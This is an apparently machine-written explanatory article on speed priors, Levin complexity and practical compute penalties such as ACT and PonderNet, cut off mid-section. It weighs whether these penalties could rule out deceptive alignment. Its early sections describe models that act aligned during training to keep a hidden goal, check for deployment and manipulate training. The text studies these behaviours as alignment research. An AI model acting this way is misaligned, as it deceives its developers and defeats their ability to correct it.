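# How practical compute penalties differ from the idealized speed prior

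## Why charging for computation might change what a network learns

A speed prior is a probability distribution that favours what short, fast programs can compute. In the theory of prediction, every program that could have produced some data is a possible explanation of them, and a speed prior determines how much weight each program gets before the data are seen. Machine-learning engineers use a cruder method, the compute penalty. They add a term to the loss (which training reduces) or subtract one from the reward (which training increases), so that a neural network is penalised for every step, layer, arithmetic operation or piece of text it uses. The usual purpose is to make a model cheaper or quicker to run. Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, have hoped that a compute penalty might also leave a model with no reasoning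 to spare for deceiving anyone.

### Many programs fit the same data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network scores well on a set of examples, but those examples seldom determine what the network will do on other inputs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward in every training maze, and more training on red doors would not distinguish them. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

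When several programs fit the training data, the training procedure's inductive bias makes it end at some of them more often than others. A prior expresses this bias as probabilities. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, treats looking good in training as a requirement, with the bias selecting among the programs that meet it. Some biases come from deliberate choices, such as a penalty on large weights or an architecture that uses the same weights in several places. Biases can also arise unintentionally. Hubinger and colleagues point to evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without such a penalty. Simple functions also tend to do well on new data, which Colognese takes as a sign that a bias can help secure a property that is hard to check during training.

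A bias can act on a program's description length, which is the number of bits it takes to write the program down, including any data stored in it. It can also act on running time, the number of elementary steps the program takes on an input, on a stated machine model. (The machine matters, because the same job can take more steps on one design than on another.)

A bias towards short descriptions and a bias towards short running times often select different programs. For example, one program might find the square root of a perfect square by trying 1, then 2, then 3, squaring each number until the result matches. That takes a line or two of code. Another might use the pencil-and-paper method that schools used to teach, which takes the digits in pairs from the left and works out one digit of the root from each pair. It needs more code because it has to keep track of a remainder and a partial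 answer. A twelve-digit number has a six-digit root, so trial and error takes between about 316,000 and a million multiplications, while the pencil method takes six rounds. Both programs are always right, so testing their answers can't distinguish them, but the bias towards short descriptions selects trial and error while the bias towards short running times selects the pencil method.

Hubinger and colleagues give a version of this argument that is closer to machine learning. Suppose that training contains a single long maze, and the program must output a path through it. Spelling out each turn takes many bits, whereas a general procedure for searching mazes takes few. A strong enough bias towards short descriptions could therefore produce a program that solves every maze, even though training contained only one. They call a learned program a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible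 outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own. They hypothesize that penalizing description length favours mesa-optimizers and that penalizing time disfavours them, because a time penalty favours working out useful heuristics in advance, during training, over leaving the network to search.

### Why deception should cost steps

A mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the one its developers trained it on. Alignment researchers worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will help it pursue a different goal later.

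Hubinger and colleagues use a three-by-three grid to illustrate how an agent can behave as intended during training while keeping a different objective. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, each a whole attempt at the task. The first two are training, and if the agent makes a wrong move in either, the training procedure rewrites its objective to A. An agent that goes straight for B therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training episodes keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows all this does what its developers want until training ends. They say this behaviour requires that the model's objective extends beyond the next update of its weights, that the model has some picture of what training selects for, and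 that it expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

This deceptive agent gets the same training score as an honest one that simply likes corner A, so the inductive bias must again determine which one training produces. Both agents plan a route to A, but the deceptive one also has to work out that going to A serves its interest in B, and whether training is still under way. Colognese lists the extra computation as making deceptive plans, checking for deployment (use outside training) and manipulating the training process. None of this improves the score, so a training process that penalizes average computation should favor the honest agent.

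*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* illustrates the argument with an office analogy. A boss's ideal employee wants to do the task and thinks about it. Another employee does the task because the boss asked, and may drift from there into thinking about evaluations, then about impressing the boss's boss, and eventually about taking the boss's job. If all the available thinking goes into the task, none is left over for this drift to begin.

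Part of this is true by definition, because Colognese counts as misbehaviour only what contributes nothing to performance, so misbehaviour always takes extra computation. The rest depends on assuming that for each deceptive program there is an honest one that does the same useful work without the misbehaviour, and that training can find it. Colognese concedes that if the search covers too narrow a range of programs, the fastest one that performs well might be deceptive, though he thinks this unlikely. The argument also leaves open how many steps the scheming takes, and if it takes very few, a modest penalty hardly changes the ranking.

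Hubinger and colleagues raise a different worry, and call a time penalty "a double-edged sword". Their example is evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that care about food, company and avoiding pain. Acting on these proxies takes little computation, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. If training under a time penalty produces a mesa-optimizer, the penalty may favour one that pursues a convenient proxy over one that models the full intended objective, even if the proxy does somewhat worse on the task. A proxy-seeking model need not be deceptive, but it is misaligned, and the time penalty would be partly responsible.

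### From minimal circuits to loss functions

The hope goes back to *Open question* (Christiano, 2018), which asked whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an older word for a learned optimizer that has its own aims and predicts well only as long as that serves them. A boolean circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, so its size limits how much computation it can perform. Christiano's intuition was that the smallest circuit would not contain a daemon, because a daemon does unnecessary computation. It reasons about whether it should predict well, and throughout training the answer is yes. Replacing that reasoning with a fixed "yes" would give a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and can never reach a different answer.

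Christiano marked the post as very informal and saw a serious obstacle to turning the intuition into a proof. The natural proof would take any daemon and show how to build a smaller circuit from it. But the parts of a computation can be tangled together, in the extreme case by cryptographic scrambling, and then no efficient procedure can extract the daemon. He valued the question as practice for harder problems but doubted that it mattered much in itself, because almost all realistic learning procedures are strongly biased towards simplicity and so never select for computational efficiency alone.

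Hubinger and colleagues offered a "speculative conjecture" in 2019 that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger soon afterwards sketched an argument that some minimal circuits are deceptive. *Musings on the Speed Prior* quotes the report in which Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra considered penalizing computation time to help with a related problem, eliciting latent knowledge. The aim there is to train a model to report what it knows truthfully instead of telling people what they would conclude themselves. To imitate a human's answer, a model has to run through the human's whole chain of inference, which seems to take more computation than looking up the answer in its own knowledge. They considered this approach more promising than their earlier ideas, but claimed only that they could not rule it out.

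The post *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* gives a general form of the conjecture, which is roughly that if a set of tasks can be solved without deception, then a program that reaches a given level of performance on them is not deceptive, provided that it is minimal on some measure of speed. That measure could be the average or maximum number of steps for a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer), or the size or depth of a circuit. The post also lists penalties that might put the idea into practice, including ones on the total size of a network that grows during training, the average number of activations per task, and the network's estimated depth. Its author acknowledged that much of the argument lacked formal proof, and that it was unclear how well these notions of speed carry over to neural networks.

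Christiano's intuition concerns the smallest circuit, which has no removable parts. Training with a compute penalty finds a network that uses less computation than it otherwise would, but that network may still do plenty of computation it doesn't need.

### Two things called a speed prior

Both the term "speed prior" and the idea behind it have changed since Schmidhuber introduced them in 2000. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, he used the prior to study what probability distribution the history of our universe might have come from, and deceptive models played no part. He postulated that everything too hard to compute within time $t$ should have a total probability of at most about $1/t$. From this he concluded that the universe will last $2^n$ times longer than it has so far with probability at most $2^{-n}$, which is less than one in a thousand for a factor of 1,024. *The Speed Prior*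 (Schmidhuber, 2002) contrasts this prior with Solomonoff's, the best-known theoretical prior, which weighs programs by length alone and so gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) identify two properties that make a distribution a speed prior. The first is Schmidhuber's bound on the total probability of everything that takes longer than $t$ to compute. The second is that, as a sequence grows, programs much slower than the fastest one that produces it contribute a share of its probability that shrinks toward zero. They knew of only two distributions with both properties, Schmidhuber's and a variant of their own, and proved that neither can be computed in polynomial time, the usual minimum standard for a practical calculation.

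Alignment writers use "speed prior" for almost any bias towards less computation. A commenter under the 2022 post objected to this usage. The post introduces the speed prior as a potential technique against deceptive alignment, which the commenter said explains why alignment researchers care about the idea, but not what it is or why anyone invented it. The commenter guessed that people had first mentioned Schmidhuber's prior as related to Solomonoff's, then gradually kept only the part about penalizing computation time. The commenter suggested writing "a speed prior" for the general notion, and another participant agreed. In that usage, "the Speed Prior" is Schmidhuber's distribution, "a speed prior" is any relative of it, and a compute penalty is the term that engineers put into a loss.

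The distinction matters for more than tidiness, because a penalty is a different kind of object. In its simplest form it changes what training minimizes to

$$\text{total loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{computation used},$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much loss one unit of computation costs. This is not a probability distribution over programs, and it says nothing about how long a program is. The network's existing biases, including the one towards simple functions, stay in place underneath it. An argument that works for the Speed Prior can fail for a compute penalty in four places.

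One difference between the speed prior and practical compute penalties is how they penalize running time. In the version of the speed prior that Filan and colleagues define, a program's weight halves with each extra bit of length and halves again whenever its running time doubles. Going from a thousand steps to two thousand therefore reduces the weight by the same factor as going from a million to two million. With a flat penalty per step, the second increase adds a thousand times as much penalty as the first.

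Practical compute penalties can also differ from the speed prior in how they treat memorized content. A lookup table stores the answer to each input and retrieves it instead of computing it. A speed prior penalizes every bit of a program, including all the table's entries, while a penalty on steps counts only the retrieval. Unless the penalty also covers the size of the network, storing more answers in the weights doesn't increase it.

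A compute penalty counts only the computation in the network's own runs, not the search that happens during training. The training procedure can do this search over many updates and store the result in the weights, where the network can reuse it with little computation. Doing a long computation once and storing the result for reuse is called amortization. The stored results might include one such as "behave well for now". A speed prior penalizes a program for such a result either way, in steps if the program recomputes it and in bits if the program stores it.

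The last difference is the span over which computation is penalized. A speed prior penalizes all the computation in the run that produces the whole output. A practical penalty might apply to one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to output), one decision, an entire episode, or an average over many tasks. Colognese acknowledges that a program whose memory lasts from one episode to the next can store information useful for deception and reuse it without recomputing it. A long piece of scheming may add very little computation per decision when spread over thousands of decisions.

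## Levin complexity and the speed prior

A speed prior has to weigh a program's length, measured in bits, against its running time, measured in steps. The computer scientist Leonid Levin found a common scale for the two. The Levin complexity of a string of bits $x$, written $Kt(x)$, is

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p}\,\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\}.$$

Here $p$ can be any program that prints $x$ on a fixed universal computer (one that can run every program), $|p|$ is its length in bits, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to print $x$. Suppose a 10-bit program prints $x$ in $2^8$ steps. Its score, $|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)$, is $10 + 8 = 18$. A 5-bit program that takes $2^{20}$ steps to print the same string scores 25. The Levin complexity of $x$ is therefore 18, unless some other program scores lower. Kolmogorov complexity, an older measure, counts only length, so it would be 5 or less.

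### Why the time term is a logarithm

The logarithm comes from a method of searching through programs called universal search, or Levin search. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, points out that if we have two algorithms for a problem and don't know which is faster, running both at half speed solves the problem in at most twice the time the faster one needs. Levin search extends this idea to every possible program. There are infinitely many, so they can't all get equal shares of the computer's time, and a program of length $|p|$ gets a share of $2^{-|p|}$. These shares add up to at most one if no program is the beginning of another, a condition that also lets the computer tell where a program ends.

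The search proceeds in phases. In phase $i$, every program of at most $i$ bits starts afresh and runs for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so its allowance doubles from one phase to the next. A program finishes in phase $i$ if its running time fits within the allowance:

$$t(p,x) \le 2^{\,i-|p|}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad |p| + \log_2 t(p,x) \le i.$$

Levin complexity is the minimum of the left side of the second inequality, so $Kt(x)$, rounded up, is the number of the phase in which $x$ first appears. The time term is a logarithm because the allowances double with each phase.

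The 10-bit program above gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 128 in phase 17, which is still too few. It finishes in phase 18, when it gets $2^{18-10} = 256$ steps. Because the shares add up to at most one, all the programs in phase $i$ together take at most $2^i$ steps, so phases 1 to 18 take fewer than $2^{19}$, or about 524,000. That is about two thousand times the 256 steps the program would take alone. A factor of $2^{10}$ arises because nobody knows in advance which 10-bit program will work, and a factor of 2 because every phase repeats the work of the earlier ones. Filan and colleagues use a looser count that treats every string of up to $i$ bits as a program, including strings that begin other programs. All the programs of a given length then take $2^i$ steps between them in phase $i$. The 10-bit program still finishes in phase 18, but the total rises to about 8.9 million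 steps.

*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026, first published in 1984) uses the same idea with natural logarithms. An algorithm can list all strings of $Kt$ complexity $n$ in time $e^n$, and $Kt$ is, up to a constant factor, the smallest measure that allows such a listing. Levin also applies it to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. Trying candidate solutions in order of their $Kt$ complexity given the problem, instead of their length, is as fast as any other algorithm up to a constant factor.

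Universal search also makes $Kt$ computable, which Kolmogorov complexity isn't. When looking for the shortest program that prints $x$, you can never be sure that a shorter one, still running after a billion steps, won't eventually print it. A search for $Kt$ can stop once $x$ appears. If that happens in phase 18, any program still running must have a length plus log runtime above 18.

The weakness of universal search is its constant factor of about $2^{|p|}$, which has more than 300 digits for a 1,000-bit program. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Marcus Hutter avoids this factor by searching for proofs of how long programs take and spending significant time only on running the program with the best proven bound. But his method adds a large fixed delay, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, thinks could make it infeasible too. Schmidhuber's own practical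 version of universal search keeps the solutions to earlier tasks in memory so that later programs can call them. On a personal computer, it first learned to print a row of 1s followed by an equal number of 2s, then took a few more days to find a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks.

### Schmidhuber's prior

Universal search stops when it finds a solution. Schmidhuber removed the test for a solution and let the phases continue forever. The resulting algorithm, which he called FAST, prints everything any program can print. He showed that it prints each string as quickly as that string's fastest program, up to a constant factor. He then used its phases to define a prior.

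Solomonoff's prior, which Schmidhuber wanted to replace, is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $p \to x$ means that program $p$ prints something beginning with $x$. This is the probability that a universal computer will print $x$, perhaps followed by more, if coin tosses supply its program. Running time appears nowhere in the formula. Imagine a program that works out, by playing through every possible continuation, whether White can force a win from each of a million chess positions. The program might take ten thousand bits, so its million-bit answer has a probability of at least $2^{-10{,}000}$, whereas a typical string of that length has about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Solomonoff's prior thus strongly favours an answer that no existing computer could produce. Schmidhuber's objection was that data so hard to compute are not simple in any ordinary sense.

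His alternative, the Speed Prior, is

$$S(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \to_i x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $p \to_i x$ means that $p$ prints $x$ within its allowance in phase $i$ of FAST. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and counts half as much. This implements his postulate of a $1/t$ limit on everything too hard to compute within time $t$.

Schmidhuber supported the postulate by assuming that a deterministic program generates the data on a machine with limited resources. This assumption is stronger than Solomonoff's, which requires only that the probabilities behind the data be computable and so leaves room for real chance. In Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, the text of a lecture, Schmidhuber compares this with the files on an ordinary computer. Most take microseconds to compute, some take seconds, a few take hours and very few take days.

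Schmidhuber also gave a procedure, GUESS, that prints a string beginning with $x$ with probability $S(x)$. It starts with a time limit of one step and generates a program at random while running it. Whenever the program reaches a bit that doesn't exist yet, a coin toss decides the bit and the time limit halves. Whenever the program exceeds the limit, another toss either doubles the limit or ends the run. To produce the 10-bit program and run it for $2^8$ steps, ten tosses must give the right bits. The limit must also double eighteen times, ten to offset the halvings and eight to reach $2^8$. The probability is therefore about $2^{-28}$.

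An extra bit of program reduces this probability twice, since the toss must come out right and the remaining time halves. Filan and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor,

$$S(x) \approx \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)},$$

so the Speed Prior penalizes description length twice as heavily as Levin complexity does.

Under the speed prior $S$, the probability that the next bit after $x$ is 1 is $S(x1)/S(x)$, where $x1$ is $x$ followed by a 1. For long observations, Schmidhuber recommends predicting the continuation that gives the whole string the lowest Levin complexity.

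Schmidhuber applied the Speed Prior to physics by supposing that the history of the universe is a sample from it. Besides estimating that the universe will not get many times older, he predicted that apparently random events, such as the decay of neutrons, follow a fast pseudo-random generator that physicists have not found yet. He also predicted that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would need too much computation. The argument depends entirely on his supposition, and he claimed only that no physical evidence contradicts it. He acknowledged that the prediction about randomness may be impossible to refute within any time fixed in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) later adapted the Speed Prior for quantum algorithms, restricting it to programs of a fixed length, which is an odd use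 given his prediction about quantum computers.

### A variant with a proven loss bound

How well does a speed prior predict? Before 2016 the known guarantees for Schmidhuber's prior covered only data drawn from a distribution like the prior itself. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that uses the cost in Levin's definition directly:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \to x} 2^{-(|p| + \log_2 t(p,x))} = \sum_{p \to x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}.$$

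The 10-bit program with 256 steps now contributes $2^{-18}$.

Their main theorem applies to data drawn from any probability distribution $\mu$ that is estimable in polynomial time. This means that some program can compute the probability of a string, up to a constant factor, in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the string's length. A biased coin qualifies, and so does any sequence that a program prints in polynomial time. The predictor sees the data one bit at a time and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 for each prediction, for example 1 for each mistake. Let $L_\mu$ be the expected total loss over $n$ bits for a predictor that knows $\mu$, and $L_{Kt}$ the loss for one that uses $S_{Kt}$. Then

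$$L_{Kt} - L_\mu \le 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_\mu D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n).$$

$D_n$ measures how far the probabilities that $S_{Kt}$ assigns to the data fall short of the true ones, and it grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$. The informed predictor loses at most $n$, so the extra loss is at most of order $\sqrt{n \log n}$. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, even the informed predictor is wrong about a tenth of the time, so the speed prior's extra mistakes shrink toward zero as a fraction of the total as $n$ grows.

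If $\mu$ is deterministic, $L_\mu$ is zero and the number of mistakes grows only logarithmically. Each time the predictor is wrong, it had given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. That probability can never fall below $2^{-|p|}/t$, the contribution of the program $p$ that generates the sequence in $t$ steps, so there can be at most $|p| + \log_2 t$ mistakes. For a 500-bit program that needs $n^3$ steps to print $n$ bits, the time term is about 60 over a million bits, so the predictor makes at most 560 mistakes. The next million bits raise the limit by three. If the time term grew in proportion to $t$ instead, the limit would exceed the number of bits.

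Schmidhuber's prior has the same kind of guarantee for deterministic sequences, with $2|p|$ in place of $|p|$. For random data, the doubled length penalty is a serious obstacle. No program can compute the outcomes of fair coin tosses, so a program that prints $n$ of them must contain about $n$ bits specifying them. Their true probability is $2^{-n}$. $S_{Kt}$ reduces this only by a polynomial factor for time, but Schmidhuber's prior gives them about $2^{-2n}$. The proof method then gives a bound that grows in proportion to $n$, which is useless. Filan and colleagues left open whether a different proof could succeed, though they suspected that the result is false for Schmidhuber's prior.

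However, the variant is harder to compute. The times below are for their algorithms, which approximate each prior to within any chosen relative error.

| Data | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' variant |
|---|---|---|
| Any string of $n$ bits | exponential in $n$ | doubly exponential in $n$ |
| First $n$ bits of a sequence that some program prints in polynomial time | polynomial in $n$ | exponential in $n$ |

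Both algorithms run the phases of FAST until the unfinished programs can contribute little more. After $k$ phases, the remaining contributions to Schmidhuber's prior total at most $2^{-k}$. For $S_{Kt}$, the only available limit is about $2/k$, because very many long programs with short running times might still add up to a significant total. Suppose a 20-bit string has a probability of about $2^{-20}$ under $S_{Kt}$ and $2^{-40}$ under Schmidhuber's prior. Estimating its probability to within half its value takes 42 phases for Schmidhuber's prior, or some 360 trillion steps. For $S_{Kt}$, it takes about four million phases, or more than $2^{4{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

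A cleverer algorithm might do better, but none can approximate either prior in polynomial time for every string. If one could do so for $S_{Kt}$, a program could use it to build a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit that is less likely under the prior. By the theorem, the predictor should make only logarithmically many mistakes on this sequence, but it would be wrong at every bit, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning works for Schmidhuber's prior and, more generally, shows that no polynomial-time predictor can learn every polynomial-time sequence.

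A method with a weaker guarantee can avoid this problem. Filan and colleagues compare their variant, $S_{Kt}$, with a method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989, which runs in polynomial time. Unlike $S_{Kt}$, Vovk's method requires the user to choose in advance a limit on how long the computation behind the data may take, and it has no guarantee for data that exceed that limit.

### How the priors price time, storage and search

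$S_{Kt}$ penalizes running time only lightly, because doubling a program's running time adds no more than one bit to its penalty. To find the square root of a single twelve-digit number, the trial-and-error program from the previous section may need a million multiplications, while the pencil method needs six rounds. Even if each round took no longer than one multiplication, the pencil method would save only about 17 bits, the space of two typed characters. Its extra code surely takes more than that, so $S_{Kt}$ favours trial and error. With a thousand-digit number, the saving grows to about 1,650 bits, and $S_{Kt}$ probably favours the pencil method.

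Adding a little computation to a long run barely lowers a program's weight. If unnecessary work makes a program run 1 percent longer, the program loses about 1 percent of its weight, equivalent to 0.014 bits. A deceptive program that needed only that much extra computation would therefore be nearly as probable as its honest counterpart.

Stored data add far more to Levin complexity than running time does, since a memorized answer lengthens the program just as an instruction does. A program that stores a thousand 20-bit answers needs 20,000 bits for them, unless they follow a pattern that allows a shorter description. If the program can instead find each answer by testing up to $2^{20}$ candidates, at one step per test, all thousand searches together take about $2^{30}$ steps. This adds at most 30 bits, plus the code for the test. A lookup table is therefore usually an improbable explanation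 of a long string.

The example also shows that search inside a program is penalized, since every candidate tested adds to $t$. For a single answer, searching and storing have similar penalties. Testing $2^{20}$ candidates adds at most 20 bits for time, and storing which candidate succeeded adds 20 bits for length. Storing may have a slightly lower penalty under $S_{Kt}$, because the program no longer needs the code for the test. Under Schmidhuber's prior, the stored answer adds the equivalent of 40 bits, so searching usually has the lower penalty.

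### A prior over data

In all these results, $x$ is a string of observations, and each program is a possible explanation of how it arose. A predictor based on the prior combines the predictions of all the programs rather than choosing one, and the enormous amount of computation this takes doesn't affect any program's weight.

The loss bounds of Filan and colleagues limit the mistakes of a mixture of programs that predicts a sequence. Training a neural network instead produces one set of weights that must respond to many separate inputs. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats trained models as the programs to be ranked when it discusses whether a speed prior could eliminate deceptive reasoning. The bounds don't determine which trained model a penalty on computation would select, or what that model would do outside training.

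The distinction also applies to Schmidhuber's work on neural networks. In earlier experiments, he used a search procedure much like GUESS to find programs that print a network's weights, and reported that the resulting networks did extremely well on new data in several toy problems. The network was the string $x$, so the search favoured weights that a short, fast program could write out, which is not the same as favouring a network that computes its answers quickly.

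Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses Solomonoff's prior to predict its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Schmidhuber proposed a version called AIS that makes its predictions with the Speed Prior instead. This prior gives less weight to environments that are slow to compute, but it does not penalize the agent's own planning.

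## Charging a network for steps, layers and FLOPs

A penalty on a neural network's computation can change the network only if the amount of computation can vary, and in most networks it hardly does. Engineers often measure computation in FLOPs (floating-point operations), which are single additions or multiplications. A standard language model with a billion weights performs about two billion FLOPs for every token (a word or piece of a word), however hard the next token is to predict. It multiplies by every weight each time, even weights that training has set to zero.

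Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moving the weights in the direction that lowers it. If the network uses two billion FLOPs whatever its weights are, a penalty on FLOPs adds the same constant to the loss everywhere, so the penalty's gradient is zero. Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ only makes that constant larger. A compute penalty therefore needs an architecture that can vary how much computation it does, and a way for the gradient to influence that amount.

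### Adaptive Computation Time

A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly, so the number of repetitions can vary. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a method, ACT, that uses this flexibility. Ideally, Graves wanted the network to solve each problem in the fewest possible steps. But he noted that finding this minimum in general would amount to computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do, so he added a penalty on steps to the loss instead.

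After each step $n$, the network produces a provisional output $y_n$ and a halting value $h_n$ between 0 and 1. It stops at the first step $N$ where the halting values add up to at least 0.99. The remainder $R$ is what the earlier steps leave over:

$$N = \min\{n : h_1 + \dots + h_n \ge 0.99\}, \qquad R = 1 - (h_1 + \dots + h_{N-1}).$$

The final output is an average of the provisional ones, in which each step before the last has weight $h_n$ and the last has weight $R$. The ponder cost is $N + R$, and training minimizes

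$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,(N + R).$$

With halting values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops at step 3, the remainder is 0.5 and the ponder cost is 3.5.

$N$ is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so Graves treats it as a constant and differentiates only $R$. Raising any halting value before the last lowers $R$ by the same amount, so the penalty pushes all of these values up until their total reaches 0.99 one step sooner. In the example, that happens when the first value rises to 0.69, and the ponder cost then drops abruptly from about 3.0 to 2.3. Graves at first described the cost as smooth, but colleagues pointed out these jumps. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots one of them. The task loss also affects the halting values, because raising $h_n$ moves weight from the last output to the $n$th. If the earlier output is as good as the last, only the penalty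 affects the choice, which pushes the network to stop earlier.

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as a probability of stopping. The networks learned to lower the expected number without running for fewer steps, which he calls cheating. Suppose the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 0.9. The total passes 0.99 only at step 10, so the network runs for ten steps. But it has only a 2 percent chance of getting past step 1, so the expected number of steps is about 1.2. The tenth output has very little weight in the average, and the networks compensated by making it much larger than the first.

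The penalty Graves adopted avoids this loophole, but it still counts only steps. Each step is penalized equally, regardless of how many units the network has or what they compute.

He trained 20 networks at each of many penalty weights. In one task, the network received a list of 64 numbers, of which between 1 and 64 were 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to tell whether the number of 1s was odd. Without ACT, the networks were wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With ACT and a penalty weight of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5 percent. At intermediate penalty weights, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries. Under heavy penalties, the number of steps stayed flat and the networks made more errors on harder inputs.

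Graves suspected that networks under heavier penalties processed larger chunks of the list at each step. The penalty is no higher for a step that covers eight entries than for one that covers two, so it encourages networks to do more work in each step.

ACT networks learned to add numbers of up to five digits at every penalty weight tested, and the most efficient used about one step per digit. In sorting up to 15 numbers, ACT cut the error from about 12 to 6 percent but took roughly nine times as much computation. In a task that chained together simple logic operations, some networks took more than ten steps over a single operation, even though it was the easiest case. On text from Wikipedia, ACT hardly improved predictions, but the networks took extra steps at spaces and even more at commas and full stops. They took no extra steps over random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict no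 matter how much computation is used.

### PonderNet

ACT's results depended heavily on the penalty weight, which Graves had to choose by hand. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, tried to make the method more stable by treating the stopping time as random. The halting value $h_n$ is now the probability of stopping at step $n$ if the network has not stopped already, so the overall probability of stopping there is

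$$p_n = h_n\,(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{n-1}).$$

Halting values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 give probabilities of 0.2, 0.24 and 0.336, with the rest left for later steps. If $\ell_n$ is the task loss of the answer at step $n$, training minimizes

$$\sum_n p_n\,\ell_n + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G).$$

$G$ is a geometric distribution, which describes a process that stops with the same probability $g$ at every step and so lasts $1/g$ steps on average. The KL divergence measures how far the network's stopping probabilities depart from $G$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that departure.

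During training, the network runs until the probability that it would have stopped reaches 95 percent. The loss includes the answer at every step, weighted by the probability $p_n$ of stopping at that step. Each $p_n$ therefore has an exact gradient, which moves probability towards steps with a low loss. The loophole that Graves found no longer works, because if a network has a 98 percent chance of stopping at step 1, its answer there gets 98 percent of the weight in the task loss. The network saves computation only after training, when it draws a random number at each step to determine whether to stop.

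Banino and colleagues say that they do not explicitly minimize the number of steps, but their penalty does contain a charge for steps. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, expand the KL term for a prior of this shape. In PonderNet's notation, the result is

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G) = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[n] - \beta H(p) + \text{constant}, \qquad \lambda = \beta \ln\frac{1}{1-g}.$$

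$\mathbb{E}[n]$ is the expected number of steps, and $H(p)$, the entropy, measures how widely the stopping times are spread. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $g = 0.1$, each expected step adds a penalty of about 0.001. Of two networks with the same expected number of steps, the entropy term favours the one whose stopping time varies more. This encourages the network to try different depths during training.

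On the task of counting 1s, PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and took fewer steps. The networks settled at about three steps even when the prior's average was ten, and they failed only when that average was about one. Banino and colleagues also trained networks on lists of 96 numbers with up to 48 nonzero entries, then tested them on lists with 49 to 96 nonzero entries. PonderNet took about five steps on these and was almost always right, while ACT did no better than chance.

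PonderNet and the Universal Transformer, a recurrent network that uses ACT, both solved all twenty kinds of simple question in a test about short stories, but PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161. In a test of linking facts across memories, such as inferring that A goes with C from the pairs A–B and B–C, PonderNet scored 97.9 percent, the Universal Transformer 85.6 percent, and a system designed for that test 98.3 percent.

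PonderNet's training can still be unstable. In experiments on binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that a PonderNet-style loss was sensitive to the order of the training data and often produced networks that nearly always stopped at the same step. Training the stopping probabilities with reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy on out-of-distribution problems and less variation between runs.

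### Early exits, gates and experts

A network with a fixed stack of layers may reach its answer before the last layer. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, tested this with questions about family relationships, which are harder when they involve more links. They read out the model's prediction at each layer and found that some larger pretrained models reached a plausible answer in fewer layers on easier questions. The pattern was clearer after further training on the task. But these models still run every layer, so reaching an answer early saves no computation.

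An early-exit network has an output attached to several of its layers and can stop at any of them. If $\ell_k$ is the task loss of the answer from layer $k$ and $q_k$ is the probability of stopping there, a charge for layers gives

$$\sum_k q_k\,(\ell_k + \lambda k).$$

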